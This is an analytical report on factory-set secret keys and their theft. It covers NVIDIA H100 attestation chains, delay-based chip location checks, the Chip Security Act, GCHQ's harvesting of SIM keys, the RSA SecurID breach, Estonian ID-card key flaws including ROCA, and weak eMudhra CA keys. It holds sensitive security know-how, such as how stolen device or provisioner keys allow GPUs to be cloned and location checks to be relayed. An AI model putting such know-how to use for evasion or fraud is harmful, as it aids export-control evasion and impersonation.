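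BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, has a chain of six certificates. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the top three come with the card's software, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The card makes the last two each time it starts, and they contain fingerprints of its hardware configuration and firmware. It also has spare slots for a customer's own certificates. The H100's chain is similar, with the upper certificates in the driver and the last one made at start-up. The H100's provisioner CAs probably work like the ones for switch trays, but NVIDIA has not confirmed this.

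### What each key would give a thief

Seven kinds of key matter to the check of an H100, including two that are outside the GPU's own chain.

| Key lost | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Attestation key | Sign false reports for one GPU, until verifiers refuse that firmware version |
| Device identity key | Certify new attestation keys for that GPU, whatever the firmware |
| Provisioner CA key | Mint GPUs |
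| Model CA key | Set up new provisioner CAs below that model certificate |
| Root key | Build a complete false chain that every verifier accepts |
| Revocation service's signing key | Make a revoked certificate look good, if he can also intercept the verifier's connection |
| Key that signs the lists of approved firmware | Make altered firmware look approved, if he can deliver a false list |

A thief who has a GPU's device identity key can clone that one GPU on an ordinary computer, without repeating the computation in the GPU. The thief can generate any key pair and use the stolen key to sign an attestation certificate for it, containing any firmware fingerprint. The right fingerprint values are easy to find because NVIDIA has to give them to every verifier.

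Someone with a provisioner key can do the same for GPUs that never existed. If the inspector has no register of keys, these fictitious GPUs could fill the gaps in an inventory after the real chips have been moved elsewhere.

The key for the firmware lists is less useful to a thief on its own. The GPU only starts firmware signed by NVIDIA, so the thief would also need the firmware signing key to run altered firmware.

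Recovering from the theft of a provisioner key would be difficult. NVIDIA could ship a new provisioner certificate with its next driver, but each GPU's device certificate would still be signed with the stolen key, which the thief could also use to sign certificates for fake GPUs. Revoking the old provisioner certificate would make every genuine GPU under it fail the check. Each would then need a new device certificate, and NVIDIA would need a register of genuine device keys to tell the real GPUs from the fakes. On BlueField-3, the old certificate is in write-protected memory, so replacing it in the field might be impossible.

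### What NVIDIA has not published

The likelihood of any of these losses depends largely on what happens at the factory, and little about that is public. NVIDIA does not appear to have disclosed whether the H100 generates its fused key itself or the factory injects it. The phrase "burned into fuses" would fit either.

NVIDIA may keep copies of the keys if the factory injects them, but nobody has said publicly whether it does. The company relies on injected secrets in its Jetson modules, but that is weak evidence of how it provisions keys for its data-centre GPUs, which cost far more and have a different chain.

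NVIDIA has not named the contractors that operate its provisioning stations. Other companies manufacture its GPUs, so employees of at least one of them probably work near the stations. Outsiders don't know which countries the stations are in, how many GPUs each provisioner CA has certified, or whether anyone compares the number of certificates with the number of working chips.

The design's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes that an attacker may control the host computer, replace firmware and tap the connections to the GPU. It excludes opening the chip's package to probe its wiring, because this is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator. It is less reasonable when the attacker owns thousands of GPUs and has a good laboratory, because such an owner could afford to ruin some of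 them.

### Estimating location from signal delay

US export policy has nonetheless begun to rely on this kind of check. In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free, optional service that maps a data-centre operator's GPUs, monitors the hardware's health and verifies its integrity cryptographically. The company has since moved towards requiring it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that NVIDIA would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. NVIDIA said that the program already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs.

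The software is meant to verify the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It estimates location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, as EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

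Delay can limit how far away a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, often called a landmark, sends a challenge and times the answer:

distance ≤ speed of light × (round-trip time − time the chip needs to answer) / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 150 km of distance. A GPU 2,500 km from the landmark could not reply in less than about 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, cables take detours, and routers add delays, so a chip looks further away than it is. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring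 warehouses it is in.

This partly solves the problem of relayed answers, since an answer from another continent would arrive too late. The owner can only add delay, so he can make a GPU seem further from the landmark but not nearer. But if the verifier allows ten milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only two, the GPU can be up to 1,200 km further away than it seems.

These timing checks locate whatever holds the key. If the owner copies a GPU's identity key into a small computer near the landmark, that computer answers on time wherever the GPU is. If the timed answer does not use the GPU's key, the owner does not need to extract it, because the owner controls the server on which the software runs. Researchers have already passed off borrowed GPU attestations as local ones.

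NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement and says it will keep checking customers' sites in person after shipment. Some sellers have a reason to cooperate anyway, because a new Commerce Department rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at one reseller told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved.

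### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require checks on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

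That phrase covers much more than cryptography. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists periodic audits at the approved site, periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, location checks through a trusted landmark server, and other mechanisms the Secretary may choose. Only the landmark option would clearly depend on keys in the chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner would have time to move things before the inspectors arrived. The alleged warehouse of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests that this is a weakness, and a signed answer from each GPU would have helped in that case.

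The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said "of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America summarised his account in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it.

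Foster supports the bill and is recalling a private conversation, so his account alone is weak evidence, but other evidence backs it up. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, and NVIDIA announced its own requirement less than three weeks after the interview. This makes it hard to call rough location checks infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested, at least against a chip owner who is trying to defeat them.

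Lawmakers have sought to pass the Chip Security Act through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The House committee had already approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga (2026), a Republican representative from Michigan, proposed adding to the House defence bill a chip security section that began with an assessment of possible mechanisms. By July, the Senate's version was also due to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

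On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, so his was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December the final text was still to come and neither chamber had voted on it, so the mechanisms the law would allow and the Commerce Department's deadline for choosing among them were not yet settled.

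## SIM cards and SecurID tokens: state attacks on factory secrets

Phone networks and office login systems have relied on factory-set secrets for decades, and intelligence agencies have targeted both. The SIM card in a phone and the SecurID token, a small device that displays login codes, use symmetric keys, so the device and the verifier hold the same secret. Each secret therefore exists in at least two places from the day the device ships. With a TPM or an H100, the verifier holds only a public key.

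### The SIM card's key and the operator's copy

Each SIM card contains a secret key called the Ki. According to Sakimura (2015), a "personalization company" writes the Ki into the card so that nobody can extract it, but the phone operator needs the same key to recognise the card, so the company sends it a copy. The Intercept (2015) reported that operators generally leave this work to outside firms because it is cheaper. Each delivery of cards comes with a file that lists every Ki beside the IMSI, the number that identifies the subscriber to the network.

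When the phone connects, the network sends the card a random number, and both sides compute two values from it:

response = f(Ki, random number)

session key = g(Ki, random number)

The card returns the response, and the operator compares it with its own result. If they match, the phone and the network encrypt their traffic with the session key. The network sends the random number unencrypted, so an eavesdropper who knows the Ki can compute the session key and decrypt the traffic.

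This works on old recordings too, because the Ki stays the same for as long as the card is in use. An agency can record encrypted calls for a year, obtain the Ki afterwards and decrypt them all. It only has to receive radio signals, so the interception leaves no trace in the operator's network. A thief could also use the Ki to clone the card, but intelligence agencies have more use for the calls.

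The personalisation centre, the file in transit and the operator's database are therefore all worth attacking, and the database stays a target for as long as the cards work. The Intercept also cites earlier reporting that Australia's signals intelligence agency stole some 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator. SIM cards were designed to ensure correct billing and prevent fraud, and the companies that handled the keys had little reason to plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

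### What the GCHQ documents record

In February 2015 The Intercept published secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They describe how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected Ki keys in 2010 and 2011. One of their targets was Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, which produced about 2 billion a year and supplied some 450 operators.

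GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2015), an internal report from April 2010, is the most detailed document. GCHQ looked for keys being sent between personalisation centres and operators. Companies often sent the files by email or file transfer with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none. Analysts were already searching intercepted messages for "Ki" and "IMSI" close together. A typical search returned several thousand messages, of which perhaps a few hundred were useful, and the best of them contained several hundred thousand keys.

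The report describes a trial of software that did this search automatically, in six periods of about two weeks:

| Period ending | Email addresses found | Intercepted items with keys | Keys matched to a subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2010 | 130 | 18 | 7,802 |
| 28 January | 4 | 39 | 8,960 |
| 11 February | 18 | 42 | 1,809 |
| 25 February | 4 | 50 | 2,348 |
| 11 March | 6 | 3 | 84,937 |
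| 25 March | 9 | 8 | 473 |

Three intercepted items contained four-fifths of the 106,329 keys. Most of those keys were probably from the large Somali batch the report mentions. GCHQ had no particular interest in Somali operators, but it passed the Somali keys to the NSA. Other keys belonged to subscribers in Afghanistan, Iran, Yemen, India, Serbia, Iceland and Tajikistan.

The trial's totals understate what GCHQ had intercepted. In a two-week comparison, analysts searching by hand found 14 messages with keys from one Afghan operator, and the software found 12 from all operators, but only three messages appeared in both sets. The documents also give inconsistent figures for the largest find. A slide in GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial* lists 300,000 keys for a Somali provider, nearly three times the total in the table. The Intercept dates that figure to June, which might explain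 the difference.

GCHQ also charted all the keys it received in the first three months of 2010 for a dozen operators, and The Intercept puts the number in the millions, but the chart includes keys from partner agencies and from what the report calls "Ki generation techniques". GCHQ doesn't explain these techniques, but says that a few keys can serve as seeds for computing much larger batches. If so, some suppliers can't have been choosing each Ki at random. The Intercept's figure of 12 to 22 million keys per second is the rate at which the NSA could process keys in 2009, not a count of stolen keys.

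The software also collected the email addresses in messages that contained keys, and scored each one by how often it appeared. The highest score went to an address GCHQ had not known about, at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Such addresses were candidates for further surveillance. The Intercept found that GCHQ went through the emails of Gemalto employees and obtained some of their Facebook passwords, looking for people with access to the company's core networks. In Thailand, GCHQ saw that one employee was sending encrypted files, and noted that he would be a good place to start if it wanted to expand the operation.

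Two GCHQ documents are about breaking into Gemalto itself. *CNE Access to Core Mobile Networks* states that the agency had planted malware on several Gemalto machines and that "we believe we have their entire network". The same slide lists operators' authentication servers as a source of keys, so GCHQ was also attacking the operators' copies. *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence Wiki* lists workshop aims, including getting into Gemalto's French headquarters to reach "core data repositories" and finding a way into one or more personalisation centres, for instance in Poland. It also proposes starting on Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor. The Intercept dates this planning to 2011. If GCHQ was still looking for a way into the headquarters then, the "entire network" it believed it had may not have included the systems that held the keys.

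### Gemalto's reply

Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The company had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010. In June someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July someone sent an operator malicious emails that appeared to come from Gemalto. The company could not identify the attackers at the time but now thought they might have been the agencies. It said they had reached only office networks, which did not store SIM keys.

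Some of Gemalto's other arguments are good. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali operator whose keys made up the largest batch on record, so that batch did not come from Gemalto. It also said that by 2010 it was sending keys through a secure transfer system, with rare exceptions, and had used it for its Pakistani customers. This fits the GCHQ report, in which the automated search found nothing for two Pakistani operators and GCHQ gave better protection of the transfers as one possible explanation. But GCHQ already had keys for both operators from elsewhere, so securing the transfers had evidently not been enough to protect the keys.

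Gemalto also overstated one of GCHQ's figures when it said that only 2 percent of key exchanges, 38 of 1,719, came from SIM suppliers. The numbers in GCHQ's report count how often each kind of organisation's email addresses appeared in traffic containing keys, not how many exchanges took place, and a single message can contain tens of thousands of keys. GCHQ suggested that SIM suppliers might be using stronger encryption, which supports Gemalto's broader point.

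Gemalto's claim that only second-generation (2G) networks were at risk drew the most criticism. The company argued that someone with the keys from a 3G or 4G card could not connect to the network and therefore could not spy, but listening to recorded signals doesn't require a connection. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green objected that "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft". Green thought Gemalto was assuming either that nobody had stolen the additional keys for 3G and 4G networks or that the agencies could not work out its customers' secret algorithms.

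The documents partly support Gemalto's account for 2010. The trial software recognised only Ki keys, and GCHQ's *PCS Harvesting at Scale* lists 3G keys among the types the software should eventually cover. But this evidence concerns only one program, and the authentication servers were a separate source. Gemalto added that most 2G cards in the affected countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. This would limit how long a stolen key stayed useful for new calls, but would not protect calls an agency had already recorded.

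Both sides agree that someone broke into Gemalto's office network, and the documents leave little doubt that GCHQ intercepted keys in transit from other companies. Neither side's evidence shows whether GCHQ reached the systems where Gemalto generated its keys, or how many Gemalto keys it obtained. GCHQ's claim in its slide is only a belief, and Gemalto's denial is based on a search of old records for attacks it had noticed. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox IT, told The Intercept that a true forensic investigation of such a complex system was impossible in the time available. NSA and GCHQ declined to discuss the operation. Gemalto's chief executive ruled out legal action because the company's conclusions would be hard to prove. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards without waiting for proof.

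### The seeds of SecurID tokens

The other large theft of factory secrets took place in 2011 at RSA, an American security company. Its SecurID tokens displayed a constantly changing six-digit code, which employees typed in, usually with a PIN, to log in from outside the office. More than 40 million people used the tokens, according to lecture slides from Boston University.

RSA's factory gave each token a seed, a random 128-bit number, and the token computed its codes like this:

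code = H(seed, time, serial number)

The customer's login server held the same seeds and repeated the calculation. Sophos, a security company, points out that the server checked only that the user knew the seed, although it was meant to check that the user had the token. Anyone with the seed, the serial number and a clock could compute the code on an ordinary computer.

RSA had to record which seed went with which serial number so that customers could set up their servers. According to BornCity's *The Chinese RSA Hack from 2011* (2021), a customer's server received the seeds when the customer bought the tokens. RSA kept its own copies on a server it called the seed warehouse. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*, based on interviews with former employees, describes a firewall that let only one server on RSA's internet-connected network reach the warehouse,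 so that staff could prepare seeds for customers. The intruders used that connection to enter the warehouse and spent nine hours copying seeds.

According to BornCity, the attackers probably took the serial numbers as well. A thief needs the serial number to tell which token a seed belongs to, and must still find out who carries that token and, in most companies, learn the PIN.

RSA announced the intrusion on 17 March 2011. It said the attackers had taken information about SecurID but that it was confident this did "not enable a successful direct attack" on customers (Finextra, *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*). In May, intruders entered the network of Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles. Lockheed called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor", and officials said the attackers had combined stolen data with other techniques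 to work out a Lockheed contractor's coded password (The Register, *Stolen RSA data used to hack defense contractor*, 2011). Lockheed said it stopped the attack.

On 2 June RSA confirmed that the attackers had used its data. Threatpost's *RSA Says Lockheed Attack Not New Threat* (2011) reported that RSA had suspected since March that the thieves' real targets were defence contractors. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in Fox News' *SecurIDs Come Under Siege* that the company was now offering new tokens or extra monitoring to "virtually every customer we have". Lockheed alone replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

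General Keith Alexander, who led both the US military's Cyber Command and the NSA, told the Senate in March 2012 that the military had replaced every RSA token in the Defense Department. He said the department had seen no intrusions related to the theft, "partly as a result of our actions" (Alexander, 2012, *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*).

### Who attributed the RSA theft to China

RSA did not name a country when it discussed the attack in October 2011. Coviello said RSA could tell from the attackers' methods that two groups had taken part, and that their skill and resources pointed to a nation state (SiliconANGLE (2011)), but that evidence doesn't show which one.

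Alexander named China five months later, at the March hearing. Senator Carl Levin asked him for unclassified examples of Chinese attacks, and he immediately gave RSA as one, according to Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012). His written statement for the same hearing discusses the RSA theft twice without mentioning China. As head of the NSA he could see classified evidence, so his answer deserves some weight, but he published none of that evidence. He also described the loss loosely, calling it "underlying software" in his answer and a compromise of the tokens' algorithm in the statement, while the former employees in WIRED describe the theft of seeds. China is the most likely culprit, but anyone outside the US government has to take this largely on trust.

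### Thefts that no chip could reveal

In both cases the thieves copied secrets from computers, files and messages without needing to touch a SIM card or token. A SIM card's resistance to extraction does not protect its Ki if an email attachment contains a copy. Examining the cards and tokens would not have revealed the thefts, because the devices were unaltered and still worked correctly.

The public learned of the SIM operation from a leaker, about five years after GCHQ's trial. Gemalto had noticed intruders in 2010 but did not connect them with stolen keys. RSA did better, detecting its intruders and disclosing the breach within weeks. But only the attack on Lockheed showed that RSA's assurance to customers had been wrong. If the thieves had used the seeds less often, or against less watchful companies, many customers might have kept their old tokens for years.

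With public-key identity, operators don't need a copy of each SIM card's secret key. If each card generated its own key pair, the file that Gemalto sent to an operator would contain only public keys, and GCHQ could have read it without being able to impersonate any phone. The operator would also be unable to forge a card's answers. An operator that holds a card's Ki can produce any answer the card could, so a recorded answer doesn't show a third party which of them produced it.

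A register of public keys can also be shared safely with every verifier, because a thief can't use it to clone devices. RSA's record of seeds and serial numbers was in effect a key register, but anyone who copied it could clone every token on it.

The weak point is then the authority that signs the certificates. Attackers were already targeting such authorities by the time of the RSA theft, and Alexander told the Senate that they had hit issuers of digital certificates in the United States and Europe in 2011. A verifier with a key register could still reject identities created with a stolen signing key. RSA's customers had no such fallback, because a cloned token produced the same codes as the genuine one.

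The eSIM, a chip built into the phone, provides some of this protection. It uses a certificate to prove it is genuine before an operator sends it a subscription, but the subscription still includes a Ki that the operator also holds. Public-key cards lose their main advantage if the factory generates the private keys outside the chip, as Estonia later accused Gemalto of doing with the country's identity cards.

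## Estonian identity cards: keys made outside the chip and keys that could be computed

The chip in an Estonian identity card holds two private keys, one for logging in to online services and one for giving legally binding signatures. Cardholders can also use them to vote online. The cards came from Gemalto, whose employees GCHQ had spied on in its search for SIM keys. Gemalto's contract required each chip to generate its own keys and never release the private ones, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*.

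Estonia also kept a public directory of cardholders' certificates. Researchers used it to find that some keys came from outside the chips, and that many of the keys the chips generated were weak enough to compute.

### The same key in several cards

In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020), a researcher at the University of Tartu, analysed certificates from this directory. In several cases, cards belonging to different people contained the same private key, so their owners could impersonate each other. Two chips that each generate a random key should never produce the same one, so Parsovs suspected that a computer outside the chips had generated the keys.

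Duplicate keys alone did not prove that keys were made outside the chip, because a chip with a poor random number generator can also produce the same key twice. Statistical analysis gave stronger evidence. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and different software picks these primes in slightly different ways. Švenda's group compared more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smart card, and found small differences that were enough to attribute a public key to a particular library (Švenda 2025, *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*).

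Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) asked Cybernetica, a local technology company, to check Parsovs's claim. Cybernetica and University of Tartu researchers concluded that the keys of 74,581 cards were generated outside the chips. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told Postimees that the chance that the cards had generated those keys themselves was "microscopic".

The affected cards dated from before October 2014, and their owners had renewed them at police service points using the manufacturer's software, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. The keys were therefore generated in government offices, on machines that Gemalto had set up, yet a police audit found that the agency had not known this. Ansper thought it was probably done to save time. A chip can take minutes or longer to generate a key, while the cardholder waits at the counter.

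Parsovs reported his suspicion to RIA in February 2017, but the authority doubted him and took nearly 18 months to confirm it. By then, only about 12,500 of the cards were still in use. The police eventually cancelled the certificates of about 11,100, as ERR News' *Estonia cancels security certificates of 11,100 electronic ID cards* reported. The authorities saw no sign of misuse. Ansper said he did not know whether any investigation could determine if someone had stolen a key.

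Parsovs also found certificates in which a separate manufacturing flaw had corrupted N. A corrupted N is usually no longer the product of two large primes, which can make it much easier to factor. In one case, this led to the full recovery of a private key.

Gemalto denied generating keys outside the chips. The police took it to court and demanded a penalty of €152 million, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. That article says more than 700,000 cards had keys generated outside the chips, over nine times Cybernetica's count. The larger figure is probably the number of cards with weak keys. Gemalto denied breaching its contract, and ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA* reported that the company had brought its own case against the police.

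In 2021 the two sides settled, and Gemalto agreed to pay €2.2 million, about 1.4 percent of the claim, according to the University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022). Because they settled, no court ruled on where the keys had come from. Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, makes the new cards that Estonia introduced in 2026 (Thales' *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe*).

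### Primes with too little randomness

From October 2014, Estonian cards used a chip from the German manufacturer Infineon. These chips generated their keys internally, as the contract required, but their method had a flaw, known as ROCA. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* how to compute many of the private keys from the public ones.

To make an RSA key, a chip needs two large primes. The usual method is to draw random numbers until one turns out to be prime, which is slow on a small processor. Infineon's software instead built each prime p with a formula:

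p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed product of the first few dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from one prime to the next. A number of this form is never divisible by the small primes that make up M, so the chip spends less time testing candidates that turn out not to be prime.

This shortcut makes the primes less random. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits. M is 219 bits long, which leaves 37 bits for k, and the choice of a adds another 62, so the prime contains only 99 random bits. A prime in a 2048-bit key has about 309 random bits instead of roughly 1,024.

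Guessing 309 bits is still infeasible, but the structure of the primes allowed a better method. Don Coppersmith had shown that anyone who has about half the bits of one prime can quickly compute the rest. In Infineon's keys, a correct guess of *a* gives the remainder of *p* when divided by *M*, which is as useful as having some of the bits of *p*. *M* is much larger than Coppersmith's method needs, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of *M* that leaves far fewer remainders to try. For a 2048-bit key, this cut the number of guesses from about 2^255 to about 2^34.3, or 21 billion.

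Nemec and colleagues published these worst-case costs. On average, an attacker would need half as much.

| Key length | Guesses | Time on one processor core | Price on rented computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 600,000 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 550 million | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 21 billion | 141 years | $40,305 |

An attacker can divide the guesses among many computers, so 1,000 cores would break any faulty 2048-bit key within about 51 days. Someone who already owned the computers would pay about $944 for electricity. The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. Randomly chosen 2048-bit keys were too expensive to factor, so they generated 137,000 on a faulty card and factored the 24 that they knew would take the least work. The price for 2048 bits is therefore an extrapolation, although the measured times agreed with it.

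The method would take billions of years on 3072-bit and 4096-bit keys, but longer keys were not always safer. A 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one because the size of M did not grow evenly with key size.

### Recognising a faulty key from its public half

Anyone can recognise a faulty key from its public N, without breaking it. Suppose M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of these. The primes 227 and 499, for example, leave 17 and 79, the same remainders as 65537 and its square. Their product, 113,273, leaves 83, the same remainder as 65537 cubed. Multiplying two numbers whose remainders match powers of 65537 always gives another such number, so N has the same pattern as its secret primes.

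If M were 210, one in four ordinary keys would match the pattern by chance. With the M that Infineon used for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2^154. The test takes microseconds and identified all 3 million keys from Infineon's software, with no false alarms on a million keys from the widely used OpenSSL library.

The researchers tested the keys of about a tenth of Estonian citizens. More than half of the ordinary identity cards had faulty keys, as did all the cards for electronic use only and all those issued to "e-residents" abroad. The results also showed a mixture of keys made on and off the card, months before the government confirmed Parsovs's finding.

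Attackers can use the same test to pick out the keys worth breaking. When Estonia announced the flaw in September 2017, it temporarily closed its public certificate directory, according to the University of Tartu. This made the keys harder to collect but did not strengthen them.

The flaw extended beyond Estonia. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* lists ten other countries whose identity documents had the same weakness. It also lists affected TPMs in computers from at least Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. Nemec and colleagues found that about 24 percent of the 41 laptop models they examined had TPMs that generated faulty keys. Computer makers released updates, but the researchers write that the endorsement key "cannot be changed", so the owner might have to replace the whole laptop.

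### How Estonia updated its cards

The Estonian government was slow to learn that its identity cards had a problem. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification, a confidential memo reached Estonia in early September 2017 but named the company that had built a product around the chip instead of the chip's manufacturer. Certification records would not have helped much either, because the certificate for Estonia's card is not among the more than one hundred that refer to the chips known to be vulnerable. The card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software.

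Replacing every card would have taken at least a year, according to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*. Estonia instead used a system it had introduced in 2016 to correct certificates over the internet. A cardholder put the card in a reader at home, and the system replaced part of the card's software. The card then generated a new key pair, and the certificate authority signed the new public key.

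The new keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. Cybernetica had considered longer RSA keys, but the chip could not generate 3072-bit ones. The chip already supported elliptic curves, and most Estonian services could accept them because the country's phone-based identity system had switched to them some years earlier. The main difficulty was the number of people trying to update at once.

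On 3 November 2017 the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that owners had updated 494,000 cards by the end of March, or 95 percent of those in electronic use. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

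### What tests of public keys miss

Estonia could investigate both failures because it had the public keys of its whole population in one place. Nemec and colleagues also examined documents from three other countries, but had too few to tell whether Slovakia's problem affected every card or only one production series.

Such tests can cover a great many devices. *DROIDCCT* (2026), a study of cryptography on Android devices, checked 505 million RSA public keys and found 94 weak ones. It traced some of the weak keys to devices with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware.

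But these tests find mistakes, and a copied key may have none. Gemalto's system apparently drew attention because it gave the same key to several people and its software chose primes differently from the chip. If a factory generates good keys outside the chip, using the chip's method and never repeating a key, its public keys will look normal even if it keeps a copy of every private key.

Estonia's switch to elliptic curves weakened even the useful tests. An elliptic-curve private key is a single random number, so it has no primes that might show which software chose it. *DROIDCCT* ran 16 tests on RSA keys but only 4 on elliptic-curve keys, and found nothing wrong with 526 million of the latter. This result is reassuring about gross errors but is little evidence of where the keys came from. A government that collected public keys from AI chips would have the same difficulty determining their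 origin.

Buyers therefore have to rely on inspections and certification, which had not caught ROCA. Products containing Infineon's software had passed demanding evaluations, and Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the software only as compiled code, even for certification. Švenda, one of the researchers who discovered ROCA, found little improvement by 2025. He could not obtain the design files or source code for a later Estonian card, and could get samples only by signing an agreement not to publish. Evaluation laboratories have better access, but he points out that they also want to keep the manufacturer as a customer.

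### Eight certificate authority keys between 4 and 237

Public tests also help only if someone runs them. In October 2026, engineers disclosed that eight intermediate certificate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that certifies websites, had private keys that anyone could guess.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a fixed starting point G added to itself as many times as the private number indicates:

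public key = private number × G

The private number for the type of key eMudhra used should be random and about 116 digits long. *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026) lists the eight numbers as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone who computed the first 237 multiples of G would have found them all. Engineers guessed that someone had entered a wrong size setting or left example code in use. The certificates dated from April 2025, so the flaw had been visible for 18 months.

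With these keys, an attacker who could intercept a connection could pose as any website to software that trusted eMudhra's root. The main browsers were an exception because they also require an entry in a public log of certificates, and the logs contained no entries for these eight authorities before the disclosure. This requirement protected browser users in much the same way as a key register protects a verifier from minted identities.

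Much other software doesn't check the logs. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warned that billions of older devices and software installations might remain vulnerable. *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Mangum, 2026) quotes the security researcher Scott Helme, who named cameras, cars, medical devices and payment terminals whose lists of trusted roots are "frozen until 2039".

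Mangum agrees about devices that run Linux and cannot update, but thinks most devices built around a microcontroller, a simpler kind of processor, were unaffected. For example, a small device that trusts only its own manufacturer's root would never have accepted eMudhra's certificates.

eMudhra's keys certified websites, so they could not be used to mint identities for chips. A provisioning CA with a key this weak would allow exactly that, and any verifier that could not update its list of trusted authorities would go on accepting the false chips.

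### When the algorithm itself weakens

A well-made key can also become unsafe as attackers get better at the mathematics. One measure of this is the record for factoring the RSA challenge numbers, a published set of products of two primes. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it rose twice in 16 days in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI agents to adapt existing software to run on GPUs.

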